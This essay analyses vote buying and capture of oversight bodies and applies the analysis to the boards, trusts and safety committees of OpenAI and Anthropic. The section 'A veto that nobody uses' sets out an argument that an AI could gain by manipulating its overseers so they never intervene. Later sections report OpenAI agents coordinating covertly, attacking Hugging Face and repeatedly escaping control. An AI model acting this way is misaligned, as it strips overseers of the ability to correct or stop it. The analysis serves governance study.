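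$$k \binom{n}{k} \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k} \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The table below shows the resulting prices for the council of nine, in units of the largest loss a member can suffer. The last column applies the same reasoning to the case where members would gain from approval and a buyer wants them to refuse.

| Votes needed to approve | Price of buying approval | Price of buying refusal |
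|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 of 9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 of 9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 of 9 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 of 9 | 9.0 | 0.4 |

The price of approval jumps so much between eight votes and nine because unanimity makes every yes vote necessary. Below unanimity, raising the threshold increases that price only modestly, while the price of refusal falls throughout the table. A high threshold therefore protects the council against a rich developer under a permission rule. Under a halting rule, the developer wants the council to refuse a motion to stop, and a high threshold makes its bribes cheaper.

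These models also bear on seat diversity. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) conclude in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* that demanding majorities combined with diverse members make a committee more expensive to capture, while larger committees, open voting and voting in sequence make it cheaper. The benefit of diversity is less certain in the 2024 paper's three-member example. Members who each lose exactly one half cost 0.75 to buy if they all follow the same strategy, but 1 if they can divide into one who accepts and two who refuse. Members with varied losses cost about 0.89, so diversity raises the price in the first case and lowers it in the second. Diversity here also means variation in how much members stand to lose, which a rule about nationality may do little to increase.

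### When two buyers compete

A buyer with a rival has a different reason to pay for more votes than it needs to win. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who move in turn, where the losing buyer always gets a last chance to break up the other's coalition.

Suppose the nine council members have no preferences of their own and approval needs seven votes. A developer pays members to vote yes, and a rival then has a budget of $W$ to block the proposal. If the developer buys exactly seven votes, the rival needs to win back only one, so the developer must pay each member $W$, or $7W$ in all. If it buys all nine, the rival must win back three, so the developer needs to pay each member only $W/3$, or $3W$ in all. Someone who pays first to block the proposal can buy all nine votes for even less, about $1.3W$, because a rival with a budget of $W$ would have to win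 back seven.

So a large majority is poor evidence that a body is free of outside influence. It may show that the proposal was good, or that somebody bought extra votes as insurance. Jeffrey Banks found a counterexample to one of Groseclose and Snyder's propositions. They conceded the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the proposition by adding an assumption. The arithmetic above does not rely on that proposition.

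Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, finds that a lobbyist who can make different offers to different legislators pays the most to those slightly opposed to a change the lobbyist wants. Supporters need no payment, and firm opponents cost too much. Anyone investigating a suspicious vote should therefore look first at the members who were wavering.

### Whether separate bodies are harder to capture

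If one committee is easy to buy, a drafter might divide its powers between two. The economic theory supports this only under certain conditions.

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) studies politicians who can divert public money to themselves. If two bodies can each spend from the same budget without the other's consent, separating powers increases this abuse because both take money. Separation reduces abuse when the bodies have conflicting interests and must agree. For example, one body might set the size of the budget and the other decide how to divide it. The first then gains little from inflating a total that the second will spend, and voters can reward it for restraint.

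*Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort 1999) argues that dividing information between regulators can make collusion with a firm less likely. A single regulator who knows everything about a firm can do it a large favour by hiding what she knows, and the firm will pay her for it. If two regulators each have only part of the information, neither can do the firm as large a favour. For example, if separate bodies tested an AI developer's models for cyberattack skills and for help with biological weapons, a developer that wanted a clean report would have to corrupt both. The protection disappears if the two regulators coordinate their favours.

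*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that checks reduce what politicians can take for themselves, but also make them cheaper for a wealthy group to bribe or influence, because they gain less from office. Where rich elites have strong ways to exert influence outside elections, voters may rationally prefer a president with fewer checks. They accept that he will enrich himself because he costs more to bribe or influence. The argument concerns countries with weak institutions, but it applies to any body whose members have modest pay and face an industry with enormous sums at stake.

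### What a Security Council vote is worth

The United Nations Security Council is a good place to test whether anyone pays for votes in practice. Five permanent members have vetoes, and ten others serve two-year terms and cannot be immediately re-elected. A resolution needs nine votes. On a standard index of voting power, each permanent member has 19.6% of the total and each temporary member less than 0.2%, which suggests that the temporary votes are hardly worth buying.

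*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) cites that index but finds the opposite. It compares the US aid each developing country received during its Council term with the aid it received at other times between 1946 and 2001, allowing for worldwide changes from year to year. Aid was 59% higher during a term, but this estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

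The timing is more persuasive. Members' aid rose by nearly 170% in the years when *The New York Times* wrote most about the council, but did not rise in the years when it wrote least. Countries start campaigning for seats long before they serve, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a war. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected to the council and returned to roughly its old level after the term, which is difficult to explain by a change in the country's needs. The paper's estimated 8% increase in UN development aid is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though this aid rose by about half in the years of most coverage.

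Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, add data on how each member voted, which the earlier study lacked. The data cover 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions. A seat alone was associated with only about 18% more US aid, an estimate that again barely reaches significance. Members that voted with the United States on every resolution in a year received about 42% more, while those that disagreed even once received no increase. Controlling for how closely a country sided with the United States in the UN General Assembly reduced the 42% to about 33%.

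This confirms the link between aid and the council, but ties aid to how members vote rather than to whether they hold a seat. It does not prove that aid bought votes, because Dreher and colleagues concede that loyal members may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

The sums also count against the idea that capture is usually free. Most resolutions pass with votes to spare, and in Dal Bó's model spare votes should cost almost nothing. One explanation is that the United States wants more than the required nine votes. Research cited by Dreher and colleagues found that unanimous resolutions raise American public support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A buyer who needs unanimity must pay more because every vote is decisive.

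The United States tends to reward friendly council members with its own aid, and less friendly ones through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where American voters are less likely to notice. Around Ecuador's term on the council in 1991 and 1992, for example, US aid fell, while World Bank lending rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990. The United States has no veto over loans at either institution, but it influences them through its large vote share, a habit of deciding by consensus, and staff who shape proposals in advance to avoid American opposition. A disclosure rule that covered only direct payments to council members would miss these loans.

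Even a state with a veto can be paid not to use it. China could have vetoed the UN Security Council resolution of November 1990 that authorised force against Iraq, but it abstained. A US congressman later told the House that the administration had unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the vote. Yemen, which voted against the resolution, lost US aid. Money may also influence who sits on the council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win election.

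### How AI companies influence their regulators

Research on AI companies has described how they influence policy better than it has measured the effects. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way industry exerts influence, 13 named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research and nine named the management of information. These counts reflect what the specialists worry about and don't measure how much any rule changed as a result of industry influence.

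Agenda-setting resembles the proposal power that Romer and Rosenthal analysed. When Anthropic drafts a federal bill, Congress can amend or ignore it, so the company has much less control than a school superintendent who presents a take-it-or-leave-it budget. But a finished draft saves congressional offices work, and later arguments tend to start from its definitions. Technical standards give companies a more direct role. Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act.

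Control of information can defeat a council without touching a single seat. Suppose all nine members rely on one test report from the developer, and the report wrongly clears one dangerous model in ten. If members treat a cleared model as they would a safe one, the council approves

$$0.1 \times 73.8\% + 0.9 \times 0.4\% \approx 7.8\%$$

of dangerous proposals, about 18 times the original figure. Every member is honest, and no rule on nationality or employment would help. Independent tests would, which is why it matters that OpenAI tested its own repairs before it resumed training in October 2026.

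Companies and their investors also spend directly on politics, which can change who appoints the regulators. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Jobs are harder to police, because the reward may come years after the decision and without any agreement. Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister set up the country's AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that vetted such appointments barred him from lobbying the government for two years after he left office. Nothing suggests that he did either company a favour while in power. But an official who hopes for a similar post has a reason to please potential employers, even if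 none has offered her anything. A waiting period before she can take the job reduces its value to her, but a seat-diversity rule does not, because it applies only to her present employer.

### A veto that nobody uses

In all these cases, the party that gains control is a person, a company or a state. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an advanced AI system could have a similar incentive to gain control of the people who oversee it, even if its goal is human welfare.

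He divides a veto into two parts, the capacity to intervene and the propensity to do so. If the chance of an intervention is $v$ and the average loss it causes to the system's goal is $L$, the system can expect to lose

$$d = vL.$$

It can reduce that loss by removing the people who hold the veto, influencing them, or making itself indispensable. A goal that really requires human welfare rules out exterminating humanity, because the goal can't be met without humans, but it may still allow lowering $v$. The overseers would still have a working off switch and the legal right to use it, but they would never do so.

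A system that values welfare would count the harm of manipulating its overseers, but Clark argues that this harm carries little weight because the overseers are a tiny part of the population. Suppose the goal adds up everyone's welfare and manipulation harms only the people manipulated. In his simplest calculation, the harm then deters capture only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that capture would recover. Nine council members are roughly a billionth of humanity, so almost any gain would outweigh the harm to them. This calculation assumes, without evidence, that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare. Clark does not print specific figures because he considers the inputs weakly supported.

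The conclusion fails on several views of welfare. If the system may never violate autonomy, it may not capture even one overseer. If everyone is worse off under a power they cannot hold to account, the harm extends to the whole population and no longer looks small.

The more important condition is that the system sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, or to teach it something about its goal, has a reason to keep them independent. Clark accepts that researchers disagree about how common it is for agents to lack such a reason. His argument establishes an incentive, but not how strong it is or whether any existing system would act on it.

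His equation also implies a limit on the incentive. Capture can recover at most $vL$ and has drawbacks, so it isn't worth attempting against overseers who would hardly ever intervene. The incentive is strongest when overseers often stop the system for reasons unrelated to its goal, such as legal liability or political pressure. An active council therefore needs more protection from the system it oversees than a passive one does. The council's voting record can't show whether that protection has worked, because a council that has stopped refusing proposals may have been captured or may be receiving safer ones.

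## OpenAI's board, foundation and state attorneys general

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on Friday 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back. This is the clearest test so far of whether a body with full legal authority over a frontier developer can keep an unpopular decision in place.

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board answered to no shareholders. Three of its six members worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever joined the three outsiders in voting to remove Altman as chief executive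 and director and to take Brockman off the board. A majority required four votes, so any one of the four could have blocked Altman's removal by refusing to support it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Brockman resigned that evening. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and when talks failed on Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there and that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to do that unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman got his job back under a settlement reached on Tuesday, and D'Angelo was the only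 one of the four directors who had dismissed him to keep a board seat.

Nobody legally overruled the board, which still had the authority to refuse Altman's return. Four directors remained after the vote, and the other three could have outvoted Sutskever. But refusing would probably have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

One account blames the directors for failing to explain themselves. Their statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Toner supplied some in May 2024. According to her, the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Employees who had heard this on the first day might have hesitated to sign the letter. (The new board commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the dismissal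 was within the directors' discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required it. The review attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust and ruled out worries about product safety.)

The rival account is that others controlled the money and the labour. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its models. Employees expected to sell some of their shares at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The nonprofit could not offer them anything comparable to stay.

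The second account explains more of the outcome. The board's silence lost it sympathy, but 700 people could credibly threaten to resign within days only because another company had offered to employ them. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some of them to stay, though nobody can say how many, and the board would still have depended on Microsoft.

A board that fails to dismiss its chief executive can still use a veto on smaller matters, such as briefly delaying a model's release. A dismissal needs a successor and a staff willing to work for him, whereas a short delay only requires people to wait.

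### The Foundation's powers since October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. After months of negotiation, they agreed not to object to a different plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, calls the outcome a significant downgrade from the old structure but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

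The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Microsoft's stake was 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. It sets no voting threshold for these decisions. The powers come from special Class N shares and are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake. As Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and keep control of the company's board.

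The company also needs the Foundation's written consent for six kinds of change:

- amending its governance guidelines;
- altering its mission;
- selling itself or its material assets;
- issuing more Class N shares;
- creating other shares that vote on directors;
- changing its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder.

These vetoes protect the Foundation's control of the company. None of them covers a training run or the release of a model.

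Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. If votes match the October 2025 stakes, the other shareholders have 74% of the vote, so the Foundation needs allies with a little over 7% to block a removal. Microsoft's 27% would be more than enough, so investors could not remove a director over the Foundation's objection without Microsoft's support. If the Foundation sold its stake, it would keep its power to appoint directors but could no longer vote against their removal.

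A separate threshold applies to dismissing the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his suit against OpenAI. Schizer found that dismissing Altman now takes the votes of two thirds of the company's directors who are not employees. If everyone on the company's board also sits on the Foundation's, as assumed in the table, the company would have nine directors at the end of 2026, eight of them not employees.

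| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive, 2023 | 6 nonprofit directors | 4 | 3 |
| Dismiss the chief executive, 2026 | 8 non-employee company directors | 6 | 3 |
| Replace company directors, 2026 | 11 Foundation directors | 6, if a simple majority suffices | 6 |

The new threshold would not have kept Altman in his job in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted to remove him. Under the new rule, neither he nor any other employee can vote on the matter. Today, though, six non-employee directors would have to agree instead of three.

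The last row shows a way to get around the threshold. Suppose four of the eight directors want to dismiss Altman, two fewer than they need. If the two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board agree with them, the six could replace the company directors who refuse and hold the vote again.

That route depends on how independent the Foundation is of the company, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If they approve a sale as company directors, they will then decide whether the Foundation should veto it. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, and it requires at least two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board. The second such director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the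 campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. Two directors cannot pass or block anything by themselves, but they can object to a decision without having already approved it as company directors.

Critics doubt that the Foundation would ever use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes one, Weissman, who calls its control "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is the obvious counterexample, but it failed, and if WilmerHale was right, it had more to do with trust in Altman than with the nonprofit's mission.

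### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the power closest to a safety veto. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

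The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether each release requires approval (a permission rule) or releases can only be halted (a halting rule). They also cannot tell whether the approval right covers the start of a training run.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's suit, that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more data, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony, finds this encouraging but notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee acted. The testimony shows that the company will obey a request to wait, but without the names of the models or the length of the delays, it does not show whether the company would accept a refusal that kept it from releasing a major product.

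Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. When OpenAI gave the committee its present form in September 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All three also became directors of the new company, so with four members the committee could not reach a majority without at least two of the company's directors.

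The committee may have too little information to use its power well. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, has its own staff. Without staff, it could miss problems like those in the months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The company's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and restarted the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Even if someone had, a power to halt releases would not have covered these tests.

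The Foundation also has a financial reason to approve. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and a warrant entitles it to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The attorneys general anticipated this kind of problem, so on safety and security the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. But a director who wants a fast release for commercial reasons can usually justify it by the mission too, for example by arguing that the public would benefit from getting a useful product sooner.

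### The panel that would verify AGI

The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft created another body whose consent matters. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's earlier rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The board could therefore have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, by declaring that the company had reached AGI.

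The 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

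Requiring a panel to confirm that OpenAI has built AGI is a permission rule, but it protects Microsoft's commercial position. If the panel refused, Microsoft would keep its research access and income for longer. The panel could not stop OpenAI from building or releasing the system. When the two companies announced the panel, they did not name its members, explain who would choose them or publish the test the panel would apply.

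The panel now appears to have much less to decide. In April 2026 the companies announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments run to 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. They did not say they had abolished the panel, so it may remain in the contract, perhaps only for the research rights. There is no public record of the panel making a ruling.

### What the attorneys general can demand

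Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, the only officials in this structure whom OpenAI has no part in choosing. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires senior company managers to be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee to be available twice a year. It also requires OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations and to give notice before materially changing the safety committee's authority.

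The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. Delaware secured advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's 21-day requirement does not cover model releases. The memorandum does not let the state forbid the changes that the requirement does cover, so California would have to persuade a judge to block them.

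The attorneys general had more influence before the restructuring than after it. In 2025 OpenAI needed them not to object, and it gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The company can now go ahead unless a court stops it.

California sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the memorandum's meetings and promises of timely information did not give the state what it needed to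 know.

OpenAI's spokesman responded to California's lawsuit over AI agent attacks by saying that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI developer faces the same problem. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which reports this response, notes that no court has tested the allegations. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

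California's claims rest on its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without a nonprofit parent, so the state could have sued on those grounds even without the 2025 restructuring. An injunction could still go further than the safety committee's power to halt releases, because a judge could set conditions on internal testing.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to undo the restructuring through his lawsuit. His lawyer called the attorneys general's agreement "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). A jury rejected his case in 2026, as PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reported, and the structure stayed in place.

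A sale of shares to the public is the next likely occasion for changing these arrangements. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026, so the draft prospectus is not public. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported on 5 December that the company planned the sale for 2027 but had set no date. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the sale.

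Even if both survive, the people who hold these powers will face more commercial pressure. According to NTV, Brockman told employees in December that most projects should aim for results within about six months, because a public company's business figures attract closer scrutiny. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be accountable for those figures at the company while also deciding, at the Foundation, whether to use its vetoes.

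## Anthropic's trust, founders, employees and investors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not sit on its board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. But seven co-founders control most of the other stockholder votes at Anthropic, employees have special votes on a few matters, and the largest corporate investors have almost no votes. The present terms date from 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

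### The 2023 design

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the original arrangement, which the three designed while serving as the company's outside lawyers. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose main right is to elect directors. It would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Unlike most trusts, which serve named beneficiaries, it serves the purpose stated in the company's charter, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

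The trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first five, and trustees now elect their own successors. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments but do not need their consent. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

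The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, says these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice gives the trustees time to persuade or replace the directors they chose, but it does not let them veto the transfer themselves.

The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) reported that directors chosen by the trust first formed a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That majority lasted less than seven weeks because another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still vacant on 7 October.

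### The stockholder override

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust.

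Morley and colleagues gave no percentages, so critics could not tell how secure the trust was. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars, and a low threshold might have let a few large investors disempower the trustees as soon as safety became expensive. (Some critics also worried about a clause that lets long-standing stockholders enforce the trust. That clause probably matters only if trustees break the trust's own rules.)

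Secondary accounts mention thresholds of 75% and 85% for overriding the trust. Blocking an override would take just over 25% of the votes at the first threshold and just over 15% at the second. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders each held 3.6% or 3.7% of the Class A stock before the offering, including options, or about a quarter together. If the rule counted only Class A shares, the founders alone could have blocked an override at 85% and would have come close at 75%. Amazon and Google could hardly have overruled the trust while the founders supported it, so the more realistic danger was that founders and investors would act together against it.

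The charter in force shortly before the listing contained no such override. loops found that converting Class T into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. Delaware law also gives each class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so the trust can veto any amendment that would eliminate Class T. An override without the trustees' consent therefore had to rest on terms the trust had accepted in advance. loops infers that these terms were in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

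One suggested remedy for investor dominance was to weight each holder's votes by the square root of its shares. A company with 100 times as many shares as an employee would then have only ten times as many votes. But a large holder could defeat the rule by dividing its shares among shell companies. A stake of $S$ shares split equally among $m$ companies would have

$$m\sqrt{\frac{S}{m}} = \sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{S}$$

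votes, so 100 shells would multiply the holder's votes by ten.

Anthropic chose a simpler solution and now gives Amazon and Google non-voting stock, according to a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the prospectus exhibits also cap Amazon's stake at 12%. These terms largely settle the worry that the two companies might outvote the trustees.

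### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
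| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

"General votes" here means votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors outside Class T. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gave the same figures for the founders and the trust on the day trading began, with four of seven directors for the trust.

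A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. This dilutes the voting power of the other Class A holders but not that of the founders, because the single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general votes however many Class A shares exist.

The seven members of Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four founders own only about 13% of the Class A stock after the offering. If two members left and the rest still decided by majority, three could direct the vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

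Each founder's own Class A shares carry another 1.6% of the general votes, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%. The prospectus does not tie the founders' special voting rights to their economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, so they could sell their Class A shares and keep the other 50.1%. A lock-up prevents them from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

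Under Delaware law, the board must approve mergers and most charter amendments before stockholders vote on them, so the founders cannot make these changes with a stockholder majority alone. A sale of Anthropic would therefore take both a majority of the board and the founders' votes.

### Who can overrule the trust

According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust after the listing, but public holders cannot. The employees' part of that power comes from Class E, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity.

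| Action | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Elect the three directors outside Class T | Four of the seven founders |
| Elect or remove three of the four Class T directors | The trust |
| Sell the company | A majority of the board, and the founders |
| Overrule the trust | The founders and the holders of Class E votes |

An employee who has pledged most of her shares gains less personally from a higher share price, which might make her better at protecting the company's purpose. But her chosen charity would still benefit from a higher price, and she may care a great deal about that. The rule also gives the most votes to people with large holdings to pledge. They are probably the earliest and most senior staff, who tend to have worked with the founders longest.

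A second veto holder adds little protection if she wants the same things as the first, which Tsebelis calls absorption. Anthropic's employees may want what the founders want, since they chose to work for them and depend on them for promotion. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees backed their chief executive against his board, and Anthropic's staff might well side with the founders if they disagreed with the trustees. Employees would be a better check if some founders wanted to abolish the trust to make money, since many staff joined because of the company's stated mission.

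The override is temporary. Class F ends once most of the founders have left, and Class E ends with it. thezvi concludes that the trust will then run the company. The two groups able to overrule the trust would have lost their special votes, and its members would still be choosing their own successors, so a trust that had drifted from its purpose or been captured by one faction would be harder to correct than it is now.

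Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Those provisions require directors to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, which leaves them wide discretion. A board could defend either slowing or speeding up a release as a reasonable balance.

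### The seventh seat

Four of seven seats would give the trust a majority, but according to press accounts of the prospectus, it can only nominate the director for one of the four, and a committee that the founders will probably control must consent. If those accounts are right, the trust can fill three seats by itself, the founders' votes fill three others, and the last seat stays empty unless both sides agree on a candidate.

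The director in that seat would decide every vote on which the other six split evenly. A person acceptable to both sides could act much like an arbitrator whom two companies choose together. But the trust could nominate only candidates the founders dislike, or the committee could reject every name, leaving the board with six members, three from each side.

How much each side would concede depends on what happens while the seat is empty. Romer and Rosenthal studied this bargaining problem in school budgets; here, the trust makes the proposals and the committee accepts or refuses them.

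| Rule while the seat is empty | Who gains from the vacancy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive breaks ties | The founders | The committee accepts only a candidate it likes at least as much as his casting vote |
| Tied motions fail | Whoever prefers existing policy | Either side may hold out |
| The trust's other directors fill the seat | The trust | The committee accepts almost any moderate candidate |

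The first rule, in Anthropic's charter before the listing, let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter, loops reports. In effect, this gave him the empty seat's vote whenever the board divided evenly. According to loops, the charter would probably be rewritten again just before the offering, so the tie-break may have changed.

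Under the third rule, which is Delaware's default, when one class of stock elects certain directors, the remaining directors of that class may fill a vacancy among them unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Requiring the founders' consent would be pointless if the trust's three directors could fill a vacancy without it, so a careful drafter would have replaced the default. The rule that replaces it matters as much as the consent requirement. If the founders can both reject a nominee and win ties during the vacancy, they have little reason to accept anyone who might vote against them.

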